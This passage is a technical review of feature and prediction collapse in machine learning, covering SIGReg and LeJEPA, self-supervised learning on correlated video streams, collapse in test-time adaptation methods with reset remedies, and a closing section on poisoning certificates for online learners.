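Their theory asks which distribution of features is best when nobody yet knows the task. After training, the encoder f stays fixed and a user fits a prediction layer, or probe, to its features. For a linear probe fitted by least squares to n examples with noise variance σ², the total variance of the fitted weights is about

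(σ²/n) · Σₖ 1/λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the features along their k-th principal direction. Suppose two features have a total variance of 2. If they share it equally, the sum is 2. If one has a variance of 1.9 and the other 0.1, the sum is about 10.5, so the fitted weights vary far more from one training set to another. With a penalty on large weights, uneven features also produce a larger systematic error on at least one possible task.

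These results support equal variances but not a Gaussian shape. The argument for a Gaussian shape comes from a theorem about two nonlinear probes, nearest-neighbour and kernel prediction, which average the labels of nearby examples. These averages are biased where the density of examples changes steeply. The leading term of the bound on squared bias grows with J(p), a measure of this steepness over the whole distribution. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest J(p) and, by the theorem, is the unique minimiser of the integrated squared bias. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that it minimises the worst-case risk over later tasks.

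The theorem assumes i.i.d. examples, fixed total variance and some smoothness conditions. It identifies the best distribution for a fixed encoder but doesn't show that training will reach it. A drifting stream has no single distribution of features to optimise.

SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, is the penalty that pushes features towards the target. It projects a batch of N feature vectors onto random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard Gaussian. A cloud that is standard Gaussian along every direction is an isotropic Gaussian. For projections y₁, …, y_N, the comparison is

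N ∫ | (1/N) Σⱼ exp(i·t·yⱼ) − exp(−t²/2) |² w(t) dt

Here i is the imaginary unit. The average of exp(i·t·yⱼ) over j, taken at every t, determines the whole distribution, not just its mean and variance. For a standard Gaussian, this average is exp(−t²/2). The published code also uses exp(−t²/2) as the weight w(t), and by default it draws 256 new directions at each step. Because the directions change, even 16 per step can work better than thousands of fixed ones.

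With this weighting, the penalty averages about 1.06 on a batch of independent Gaussian features and is about 105 on a batch of 256 vectors that have all collapsed to zero. This difference makes complete collapse easy to detect, but the penalty's gradient cannot revive features whose units are all dead.

LeJEPA's loss is a weighted sum of the matching loss and SIGReg, with one weight to tune. A linear probe on a large vision transformer trained this way on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy, so the method can learn useful features from a fixed dataset without the older devices.

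### Does SIGReg enforce its target?

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that the participation ratio of LeJEPA's features stays far below the number of available dimensions throughout training. One reason is that SIGReg is a weak test on batches of ordinary size. Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions to a smaller subspace, then minimized SIGReg by adjusting the vectors with gradient descent. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed the test as Gaussian, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

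Using more random directions did not help. If r of d directions share all the variance equally, the variance of the features along a random direction fluctuates between directions by an amount whose own variance is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

For d = 64 and r = 48, this is about 0.010. The variance measured from N samples also fluctuates by chance, with a variance of about 2/N. For a batch of 256, this noise is about 0.008, nearly as large as the signal. With 1,024 samples, it falls to 0.002, and the test rejected these batches. A learner with small batches would therefore get little protection against partial collapse.

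The matching loss also pushes features away from a Gaussian shape. Das and Chaudhari show that if all views of an image have feature vectors of length ρ, the image's contribution to the loss is proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much the directions of its views disagree. If one image has D = 0.1, another has D = 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2, giving the longer vectors to the first image makes the total 0.8, while giving them to the second makes it 1.7. Training therefore gives shorter vectors to images whose views disagree more. This conflicts with the term that favors an isotropic Gaussian, in which length and direction are independent.

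Das and Chaudhari propose PolarReg, which controls the distributions of lengths and directions but lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher. Das and Chaudhari accept that an isotropic Gaussian may be the best choice in the worst case, but argue that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from uneven features. Lower dimensionality is not necessarily a defect here, as with neural collapse.

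Full rank also doesn't make features useful, as the constructions by Wang and colleagues showed. The same problem can arise under LeJEPA's loss. Suppose each photograph carries a faint random watermark that survives in both of its views. An encoder could map the watermark to a Gaussian vector and discard the rest of the picture. The embeddings of the two views would match perfectly and SIGReg would be at its minimum, but no probe could use them to tell a cat from a car.

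### When every batch comes from one period

The VICReg and SIGReg penalties depend on what each batch contains, and a correlated stream changes that. The examples below are illustrations, not experimental results.

Suppose a camera spends a long time indoors and then a long time outdoors. Each frame contains three values, p, q and q′, each +1 or −1. The value p is −1 indoors and +1 outdoors, while q and q′ vary independently from frame to frame. The network can output only two features. Since both views of a frame preserve all three values, an encoder that outputs (p, q) and one that outputs (q, q′) both have a matching loss of zero.

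| Encoder | VICReg penalty on a shuffled batch | VICReg penalty on a batch from one period | Distinguishes indoors from outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, q) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (q, q′) | 0 | 0 | no |

Within one period, p is constant, so VICReg treats it as a collapsed feature. The encoder (q, q′) has unit variance in every batch and incurs no penalty, so training on the stream favours it, even though it gives no information about the period. VICReg doesn't require the encoder to discard that information, because it subtracts the batch mean before measuring variance. A feature such as 5p + q varies enough within each batch and still separates the periods, but the penalty doesn't reward that separation.

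SIGReg is stricter because it also fixes the mean. If features follow the same standard Gaussian in each period, they are independent of the period, so no classifier can recover the period from a single feature vector. A feature that is standard Gaussian over the whole stream but always negative indoors and positive outdoors distinguishes the periods perfectly. Its SIGReg score would be about 1.06 on shuffled batches, but about 124 on a batch of 256 from one period, which is worse than the 105 for complete collapse to zero.

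The effect is weaker if the representation has many features. If only this one of 64 features separates the periods, the score averaged over random directions is about 2.3. That is still more than double the score of a shuffled batch, so training can lower the score by removing the distinction.

Repeated frames cause a related problem because they raise the SIGReg penalty. Das and Chaudhari calculate that one duplicate image in a batch of 256 raises it by only 0.8%. By the same reasoning, if a batch contains 16 identical frames from each of 16 scenes, the expected penalty is 16 times as high, even for an encoder that produces ideal features on shuffled data. The penalty would then push the encoder to exaggerate tiny differences between near-identical frames.

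A batch that mixes periods avoids both problems. A check for feature collapse on a stream should likewise compute effective rank on a fixed test set with inputs from every period, because the rank within the current batch cannot show whether the periods have merged.

### Self-supervised learning from continuous video

Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022), in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, tested SimSiam on temporally correlated video. They made one stream from Kinetics, a collection of short videos, by placing 16 or 64 frames from each video in succession. They made a harder stream by looping KrishnaCAM, first-person video that a graduate student recorded over nine months, ten times. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the features and tested it on ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%.

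They compared plain SimSiam with two versions that use a replay buffer, a store of 64,000 past frames from which training batches are drawn at random. The ordinary buffer keeps the most recent frames, while the minimum-redundancy (MinRed) buffer removes the frame whose features are closest to those of another stored frame. The last column gives the accuracy with all frames shuffled, which a real stream would not allow.

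| Stream | No buffer | Ordinary buffer | MinRed buffer | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, 16 frames per video | 17.7% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Kinetics, 64 frames per video | 7.6% | 11.7% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| KrishnaCAM | 0.4% | 1.7% | 17.9% | 19.2% |

SimSiam used its stop-gradient throughout, so the stop-gradient was not enough to make the method work on these streams. The images themselves were adequate, since shuffling the same frames raised accuracy on KrishnaCAM from 0.4% to 19.2%.

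Purushwalkam and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an ordinary buffer may not help much. In the model, frames k steps apart are redundant with probability pᵏ. If p = 0.99, about half of all pairs in a batch of 256 successive frames are redundant, but only 0.3% of pairs in a buffer of 64,000 are. If p = 0.9999, as in a very slowly changing video, about 26% of pairs in that buffer are still redundant. MinRed discards near-copies so that the buffer doesn't have to be enormous, and the researchers confirmed that the contents of its buffer were much less correlated.

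MinRed chooses frames by the features that the network is learning, so if those features collapse completely, all stored frames look equally redundant and the choice becomes arbitrary. In these experiments, the features stayed good enough for the buffer to work.

The study also tested a stream that moves gradually through four groups of ImageNet classes. Every method showed forgetting, which is not evidence of collapse. Accuracy on earlier groups fell after training on later ones, though least with MinRed.

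None of these results includes the rank of the features. An accuracy of 0.4% means that a linear classifier could barely recognise ImageNet's classes from the features. The features may have collapsed, or they may have varied in ways that were useless for the task, like the watermark code. Training may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the trivial solution.

### Correlated gradients without a trivial solution

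Correlated data can damage training even if the loss rules out a constant solution. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues trained networks on 24 hours of video in order, one short clip at a time. The networks predicted the pixels of future frames, or maps of the objects and depths in a scene. These targets come from the data and differ from frame to frame, so the networks cannot make them all equal.

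On shuffled clips, consecutive gradients pointed in largely unrelated directions. On the stream they were strongly correlated, and the standard optimiser Adam performed poorly with its default settings. RMSProp, which has no momentum, did much better, and reducing Adam's momentum recovered part of the difference. This may be because momentum accelerates the weights in a direction that suits the current scene but not the whole stream. If an optimiser keeps 90% of its running average at each step, the average of unrelated gradients of equal length is about 0.23 times as long as a single gradient. When the gradients are identical, the average is as long as a single gradient, so the weights move more than four times as far per step.

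Carreira and colleagues found that updating a network less often helped it generalise but made it adapt less to the stream. They trained a vision transformer to label the objects in indoor scenes and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. When the model updated after every clip of four frames, it scored 0.457 on the stream and 0.251 on separate videos. With updates after every 16 clips, it scored 0.302 and 0.280.

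Their best method combined RMSProp, less frequent updates and pretraining on shuffled video. When predicting object labels one step ahead, it scored 0.312 on separate videos, compared with 0.302 for a standard method trained on one shuffled clip at a time. The standard method scored 0.398 with shuffled batches of 16, so learning from the stream was still worse than shuffled training when larger batches were possible. A replay buffer of 10,000 examples, tested on the same task with batches of four, improved the overlap by only 2%.

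A dummy predictor also shows why performance on the stream is a poor guide to the quality of the features. It predicts each pixel's label from the labels previously seen at that pixel, without using the video. It scored 0.547 on the stream, higher than any of the trained networks, because successive scenes are similar. A learner with collapsed features could likewise do well online, as long as the scene changes slowly.

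Carreira and colleagues measured prediction quality and gradient correlation, not rank or dormant units. Their results offer another explanation for SimSiam's failure on KrishnaCAM. Correlated gradients alone might have kept SimSiam from learning, and MinRed would have reduced that correlation too by making batches more varied.

### Catastrophic non-learning

Brief biases in a stream can also impair learning, even if they disappear when averaged over the whole stream. In *Before Forgetting, There's Learning*, Taylor, Patil and Dovrolis (2025) studied learners that receive unlabelled data from a shifting distribution. Biases within single batches or short segments severely reduced what their models learned. They call this failure to acquire knowledge catastrophic non-learning, as distinct from forgetting, in which a model loses knowledge it already had.

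Taylor and colleagues found that stored examples can address both forgetting and non-learning, but that the best memory for one is not the best for the other. A plausible reason is that preventing forgetting requires old examples, while learning from current data requires many recent ones to form varied batches. They used two memories, each with modules designed for one of the problems, and tested this approach on streams made from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of places.

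A network can learn little without collapsing, because its features can keep the varied directions they got from its random initial weights. Only measurements of the features could distinguish this from collapse.

### Gaussian targets under drift

Many tests of continual learning would not detect the problem of correlated batches because they divide the stream into episodes. *Integrating Present and Past* (2024) describes this standard setup, in which the data distribution changes between episodes but stays the same within each one. A learner can then shuffle an episode's data so that its batches represent the whole current distribution, though not earlier ones.

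A limited search found no direct test of SIGReg as a self-supervised method on a drifting or correlated stream. The experiments by Purushwalkam, Carreira and their colleagues do not test VICReg's penalties either. The closest work uses Gaussian targets for other kinds of learning. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) applies SIGReg to agents whose data change, and *SegReg* (2026) applies a Gaussian target to networks that learn several tasks in turn, outlining structures in medical images.

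*SegReg* is based on the idea that a fixed target distribution reduces drift in the features. It uses a Gaussian because, for a given covariance, this distribution has the highest entropy and so adds the least structure. But a fixed distribution does not fix the features of any particular input. An isotropic Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so training on a new task could rotate all the features without changing their distribution. For example, if two features (z₁, z₂) become (−z₂, z₁), SIGReg stays the same on average and the effective rank does not change. A prediction layer that used the first feature now receives −z₂, which is independent of z₁, so its old predictions become useless and the network has forgotten the task even though its features have not collapsed.

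## Why do models that adapt to unlabelled test data collapse?

A model that adapts to unlabelled data uses its own predictions as training targets. If its errors favour some classes, each update can strengthen that bias, until the model stops predicting other classes that still occur. Correlated data speed up this collapse, but it can also happen on a stream whose distribution never changes. Most of the evidence is about predictions, and there is little on whether the features collapse too.

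### Learning from its own predictions

Test-time adaptation begins with a classifier trained on labelled source data, such as clear photographs. Once deployed, it receives unlabelled inputs from other conditions, such as fog or sensor noise, and updates on each batch. Most methods assume that the inputs' appearance changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same.

Entropy minimisation, a common method, trains the classifier to make confident predictions. The entropy of its class probabilities, −Σ p_c log p_c, is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, minimises this entropy by adjusting only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers.

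With two classes, let z be the score by which class A leads class B, so that A has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gradient step of size η on z changes it by

η · z · p(1 − p)

The change has the same sign as z, so it strengthens the model's current prediction. An input with z = 0.4 moves further towards A even if it belongs to B. The change is largest at z ≈ 1.54, where the model is 82% confident, and about 500 times smaller at z = 10. A confident wrong prediction therefore barely changes, and any change moves it further from the correct class.

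Predictions also influence each other through shared parameters. Suppose training changes only a bias b that is added to every z, with a step size of 1. A batch contains nine A inputs with z = 1 and one B input with z = −1, so all ten predictions are correct. Together, the A inputs push b up more than the B input pushes it down, and b rises by 0.16. If later batches have the same mix, b exceeds 1 after six steps and the model labels the B input as A. From then on, the B input also pushes b up. The imbalance alone causes this error, since the model's initial predictions were all correct.

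In a batch with five inputs of each class, the pushes cancel while b is zero. If b is slightly positive, the next step reduces it when the predictions are more than 82% confident and increases it when they are less confident. At z = ±1, b grows by about 11% per step. A balanced stream therefore protects this model on easy inputs but not on hard ones. Like the matching losses of self-supervised learning, entropy minimisation has a trivial solution, because a model that assigns every input to one class with certainty has zero entropy.

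Self-training uses the predicted class, called a pseudo-label, as if it were the true label. An update on a wrong pseudo-label raises the score of the wrong class for that input and similar ones, which makes the same error more likely in the next batch. Many methods slow this loop by taking the pseudo-labels from a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the trained network's weights, as in BYOL's target network. If the teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the trained network at each step, one bad batch hardly affects it. But if the trained network keeps the same error for 1,000 steps, the teacher moves 63% of the way towards that network.

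### Batches dominated by one class

Many adapting models have a second weakness, in their batch normalisation layers. Such a layer replaces each feature value x with

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are the scale and shift, and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. A deployed network normally uses the μ and σ of its training data. Many adaptation methods recompute them from each test batch, which can remove a change that affects all images, such as lower contrast. This works if the batch contains a typical mix of classes.

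Suppose a feature is 1.9 or 2.1 on cars and −0.1 or 0.1 on everything else. In a batch that is half cars, μ and σ are both about 1, so cars get normalised values near 1 and other objects get values near −1. In a batch of only cars, μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, so half the cars get a value of −1, about the same as other objects got in the mixed batch. In a batch of 63 cars and one pedestrian, the pedestrian gets a value of about −7, far outside the range that later layers received in training. Each input's features thus depend on what else is in the batch.

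In *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a network with frozen weights. The error rate was 20% when batches had balanced classes and 79% when they didn't. In the normalisation layer they plotted, the features' variances stayed close to those of the source data with balanced batches but moved away from them with unbalanced ones. Since the weights never changed, the distortion lasts only as long as the batches are unbalanced.

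*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) compared adaptation methods on shuffled and temporally correlated streams of images from CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, standard collections with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. In the correlated streams, images of the same class arrived in runs. The table shows error rates.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, shuffled | CIFAR10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, correlated |
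|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Batch statistics only | 21.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| CoTTA (self-training) | 17.8% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 97.0% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

Every method helped on shuffled data, but on the correlated streams all except NOTE did worse than the unadapted model. On correlated CIFAR10-C, recomputing the statistics caused most of the increase in error, and Tent's training added only three percentage points. A high error rate on a correlated stream therefore does not by itself show that wrong updates have accumulated. On correlated CIFAR100-C, which has 100 classes, however, recomputing the statistics helped slightly.

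Naturally ordered data gave similar results. On driving images with simulated rain, the error rate was 12.3% for the unadapted model, 39.6% for Tent and 10.9% for NOTE. For recognising people's activities from motion sensors, the rates were 62.6%, 64.1% and 51.0%, respectively.

NOTE normalises each input separately. It keeps the source statistics unless an input's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. For example, if a feature map has 64 values and a source standard deviation of 1, NOTE ignores a difference in means of up to 0.5. If the difference is 0.8, it corrects the mean by only the excess, 0.3. NOTE computes its updates from a memory of 64 past inputs, balanced across predicted classes. On correlated CIFAR10-C, the normalisation alone reduced the error to 24.6%, and the memory alone reduced it to 27.5%.

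Gong and colleagues also trained the source network with the new normalisation layers, so their method can't simply be added to any existing model. Because the memory is balanced by predicted class, it stops representing a class that the model no longer predicts.

### How a class disappears

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) formally defines a model as collapsed if some group of classes still occurs in the stream but the probability that the model predicts any of them has fallen to zero. This is prediction collapse, and the definition places no condition on the features.

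Their theory uses a classifier with one-dimensional inputs from two classes. Class 0 makes up a share p₀ of the stream and follows a Gaussian with mean μ₀. Class 1 makes up the remaining share p₁ and follows a Gaussian with mean μ₁. The classifier estimates both Gaussians and assigns each input to the class whose estimated Gaussian gives it the higher likelihood. It then moves each estimated mean a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs it has just assigned to that class.

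The estimates are exact at first, but the researchers deliberately change some correct class-1 pseudo-labels to 0. Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1:

ε = Pr(true class is 1 | predicted class is 0)

The analysis assumes that all class-0 inputs are labelled correctly and that the mislabelled inputs are typical of class 1. The share of the stream labelled 0 is then p₀/(1 − ε), and the average of those inputs is (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁. If m is the estimated mean of class 0, its expected update is

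m ← m + α · p₀/(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁ − m]

The following example has μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 2 and equally frequent classes. The update rate α is 0.5, far higher than a practical method would use, so that a few steps show the effect.

| Step | ε | Share of inputs labelled 0 | Average of those inputs | New estimate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 63% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.6 | 0.32 |
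| 4 | 0.4 | 83% | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.76 |

At step 5, ε has reached its maximum, p₁, and the model no longer predicts class 1. Hoang and colleagues prove that class 1 disappears from the predictions exactly when ε tends to p₁. After that, m converges to 1, the mean of the whole stream, and the class-0 Gaussian widens to cover both classes.

They also show that for m to keep moving towards μ₁, ε must be larger at each step than the fraction of the distance from μ₀ to μ₁ that m has already covered. Before step 3, m has covered 8% of the distance and ε is 30%, so m keeps moving. This condition isn't sufficient for collapse. If ε stays at 10%, the condition holds at every step, but m approaches 0.2 and goes no further, so the result also requires ε to rise to p₁.

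In practice, ε can rise because m affects later predictions. If both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1, the boundary between the classes lies halfway between their estimated means. If m moves from 0 to 0.32 while the other estimate stays at 2, the boundary moves from 1 to 1.16. The share of class-1 inputs on the wrong side then grows from 16% to 20%, even though no one has deliberately changed the labels.

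Hoang and colleagues simulated this classifier on 6,000 inputs with α = 0.05, changing 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step. The two clusters merged into one, as the theory predicts. Without the label changes, the classifier remained accurate.

The class frequencies and the two Gaussians stay fixed throughout, so this collapse requires only errors that persistently favour one class, not drift. The researchers add these errors to the model by hand to stand in for the effects of drift and correlation, so the theory does not predict which real streams will produce them.

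### Recurring conditions

A single pass through a test set may be too short to show collapse, so Hoang and colleagues exposed models to the same 15 corruptions 20 times, with correlated classes throughout. The table gives error rates for the first and last passes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | CIFAR-10-C, visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | ImageNet-C, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
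| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| ROID | 72.7% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

RoTTA and TRIBE are self-training methods designed for realistic streams. On both datasets, RoTTA was better than the unadapted model at first but worse from the seventh visit on. TRIBE was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10-C for all 20 visits but degraded when the test continued to 40. On ImageNet-C, it ended up no more accurate than random guessing among 1,000 classes. ROID, which keeps mixing the source weights into the current ones, did badly on CIFAR-10-C from the start but didn't get worse. A model can therefore perform worse than the unadapted one without progressively collapsing.

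RoTTA's predictions confirm that it collapsed. By its last visit to CIFAR-10-C, it was labelling almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as airplanes. The classes it merged tended to have similar features in the source model.

Hoang and colleagues propose PeTTA, a method that tracks how far the average feature vector for each predicted class has moved from its source value. As this distance grows, PeTTA slows the teacher's updates and pulls the weights more strongly towards the source model. Another loss term keeps the output probabilities close to the source model's. With that term alone, the average error on ImageNet-C was 68.1%, compared with 93.4% without any of these safeguards and 60.5% with all of them. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the source data, and Hoang and colleagues do not claim that it rules out collapse.

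### Resetting the model

A simpler remedy is to discard the adapted weights at regular intervals. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced RDumb, which restores the source weights every 1,000 batches. They also created the Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark, a long stream of ImageNet images in which one corruption fades as another appears. It has Easy, Medium and Hard versions.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested many methods on CCC in a single code base for *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. The results here are accuracies for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. ETA minimises entropy and has no safeguard against collapse.

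| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| RoTTA | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

On CCC-Hard, six of the ten stand-alone adaptation methods ended up less accurate than the unadapted model, but the differences are small because that model was right only 1.3% of the time. RoTTA's result on CCC-Easy is clearer, as is a test with a vision transformer on CCC-Hard, where ETA reduced accuracy from 14.8% to 1.2%. Standard vision transformers have no batch normalisation layers, so distorted batch statistics can't explain that failure.

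Resetting can temporarily reduce accuracy. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy just before and just after each of RDumb's resets and found that about 40% of the resets lowered it, by 11.6 percentage points on average, while the others raised it by 4.3. The average immediate effect was therefore a loss of about two points. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, about a fifth of the time until the next reset. Over the whole stream, RDumb was still far more accurate than ETA without resets, because resetting prevents later collapse.

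Lim and colleagues propose resetting only as many layers as necessary, and only when collapse seems likely. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the model's raw class scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities and calculates C, the negative of their entropy. A higher C means that predictions are concentrated on fewer classes. ASR resets layers when C rises above its running average, and resets more of them when the gap is larger. It starts with the layers nearest the output because earlier studies found that wrong labels damage those first.

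ASR cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a batch that really contains few classes, because both produce concentrated predictions. The running average adjusts if the imbalance lasts. Lim and colleagues also argue that an unnecessary reset can help, because it interrupts biased updates. On a correlated version of ImageNet-C, ROID with ASR reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for ROID alone.

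After a reset, ASR recovers useful knowledge by pulling important weights towards an average of their past adapted values. On a stream that repeated four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, accuracy with RDumb was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With ASR, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. Without the recovery step, it rose to 41.2%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method, including better-timed resets and keeping the early layers.

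The paper's headline gain of 44% on CCC-Hard is relative, equal to 6.8 percentage points over ROID with RDumb. The researchers chose ASR's settings using a small part of CCC-Hard but kept them for the other benchmarks. ASR increased processing time from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds per batch.

The ranking of remedies varies between studies. Hoang and colleagues tested PeTTA and RDumb on a CCC stream where the unadapted model was about 17% accurate. PeTTA averaged 36% accuracy and RDumb 25%. Lim and colleagues tested PeTTA and ETA with RDumb on CCC-Medium, where the unadapted model was also about 17% accurate. PeTTA reached 23% and ETA with RDumb 39%.

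### Are the features lost too?

Most of these studies infer collapse from falling accuracy or from predictions concentrated on a few classes. Neither measure shows whether the features now span fewer directions. In the toy network described earlier, a large bias made every prediction positive while both features stayed intact.

The same could happen in ETA, which trains only 53,100 of a ResNet-50's 25.5 million parameters. If the changes mainly affect the final scores, the features may still separate all the classes. But changes to the shift parameters in earlier layers could push ReLU units below zero on every input, which would destroy features, so knowing which parameters changed isn't enough to tell whether the features still separate the classes.

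The results with selective resets suggest that early layers often remain useful. In one version of CCC-Hard, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 16.0% when ASR reset all layers instead of only the later ones. However, ASR acts before collapse is complete, so this result is not evidence about the features of a fully collapsed model. Wang, Chi and colleagues measured features, but they found a temporary change in variance in a frozen network, not a loss of rank.

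A direct test would be to fit a new prediction layer to the collapsed model's features, using labelled examples of every class. If this layer recovered the missing classes, the collapse would be confined to the predictions. The effective rank of the features, measured on the same examples with fixed normalisation statistics, would show how many directions they still vary along.

### Recovery complexity

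A model can fail for long periods and still have a low average loss, so Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how long a model takes to recover after a shift. They define recovery complexity as the earliest time from which the probability of an excess loss above ε stays at or below δ. Here ε is a loss threshold, not the error share in the Gaussian model.

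The excess is measured against the model near the original weights that has the lowest unlabelled training loss. If a low loss does not reliably indicate correct predictions, that model may also predict poorly. Low regret has a similar problem when it is measured against predictors that use collapsed features.

The theory therefore assumes that the unlabelled loss and the true loss are aligned, meaning that their gradients point in sufficiently similar directions. Let a be the strength of this alignment. If the remaining mismatch is small enough, a simple gradient method with batches of B inputs recovers within a time of order

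C_φ/(B · a² · ε)

up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the alignment therefore makes recovery about four times as long. When the alignment is perfect, Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, without the logarithmic factor, for any method that learns only from noisy gradients of the unlabelled loss.

The factor C_φ reflects dependence between nearby inputs, which the theory requires to fade geometrically. If the dependence shrinks by a factor of r per step, then

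C_φ = 1 + 4√r/(1 − √r)

With r = 0.25, C_φ is 5, and a batch of 64 inputs is equivalent to about 13 independent ones. With r = 0.81, it is equivalent to fewer than two. Inputs from a camera that stays in one scene for unpredictable and sometimes very long periods may not satisfy the assumption at all.

The theory also limits how far the distribution can move in one step and in total. It then approximates the stream by a series of stationary periods. For a stream of T steps with K shifts and recovery time τ, the share of steps with too much loss is at most

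δ + (K + 1)τ/T

With nine shifts in 10,000 steps, a recovery time of 200 and δ = 0.05, this is 25%. The guarantee covers only loss thresholds above a constant times the size of the allowed shifts, so it is weak for large, sudden changes.

A further assumption is that training stays near the original weights and that the unlabelled loss is strongly convex there. Entropy does not always meet the convexity condition. In the earlier two-class example, it is not convex in z when confidence is below 82%, the same range in which a small bias grows on a balanced stream.

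Zhou and colleagues measured a positive alignment on three corrupted-image benchmarks, and Tent improved accuracy for every corruption. Under strong temporal correlation, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. The recovery guarantee therefore does not apply to these correlated streams, or to cases where an attacker chooses test samples to break the alignment.

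## Can an adversary cause collapse through the data?

An attacker who controls part of a data stream can make an online learner misclassify other users' inputs, forget old classes or learn new ones badly. The main experiments on such attacks measured predictions, not the rank or activity of the features. They therefore do not show that an attacker can collapse a representation on purpose, although that is a reasonable inference.

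### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. A white-box attacker knows the model's current weights, while a grey-box attacker knows less, for instance only the published weights the model had before it began adapting. Attackers also differ in how much of the data they control and in whether they can alter labels, inputs or both. Test-time adaptation uses no labels, so an attacker can alter only the inputs.

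Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, distinguish a static attacker, who alters a dataset once before training, from a dynamic one, who watches the learner and chooses each malicious item accordingly. This matches the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries, except that a poisoner usually controls a small share of the items, whereas the adversary that defeats threshold classifiers by bisection chooses all of them. The clean items can undo some of the poisoner's damage.

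### Why an online learner is more exposed

A frozen network processes each input separately, so a malicious input can cause only its own misclassification. An online learner uses that input to change weights that it shares across all inputs. Take a linear predictor w·x trained on half the squared error. If its prediction on x is too high by e, a gradient step of size η changes its prediction on another input x′ by

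−η · e · (x·x′)

With η = 0.1 and e = 3, one malicious item lowers the prediction for an identical clean input of length 1 by 0.3 and has no effect on inputs at right angles to it. In a deep network, a similar formula holds for small steps, with gradients in place of inputs. Each step also changes the weights that compute the features, so every accepted item can alter the features of other users' inputs.

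Clean data can reverse the shift in a linear model but may not revive a ReLU unit killed by one large error. An attacker's wrong label can cause such an error, as can a genuine change of labels.

### A limit on adaptive poisoning

A poisoning certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attacker of a given strength can do. Bose and colleagues derive one for attackers who see the learner's entire history. In their setting, each item is malicious with probability ε and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution. The attacker can choose any malicious item z from an allowed set, and wants to maximise the long-run average of ℓ(θ), a function of the learner's parameters θ. For any function λ, this average is at most

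max over θ and z of { E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ) }

where θ′ is the parameter vector after the next update. The reason is that in a steady state, the rises and falls of λ cancel over time. Including them leaves the long-run average unchanged, and an average cannot exceed the largest value of the quantity averaged.

Suppose a learner tracks the mean of a stream with the update θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z. Clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker chooses the other 5% of values, each between −10 and 10. The attacker wants a high estimate, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = 10θ, the terms in θ cancel and the bound is the mean of z, which is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The attacker can reach this limit by submitting 10 every time, so they gain nothing by watching the learner.

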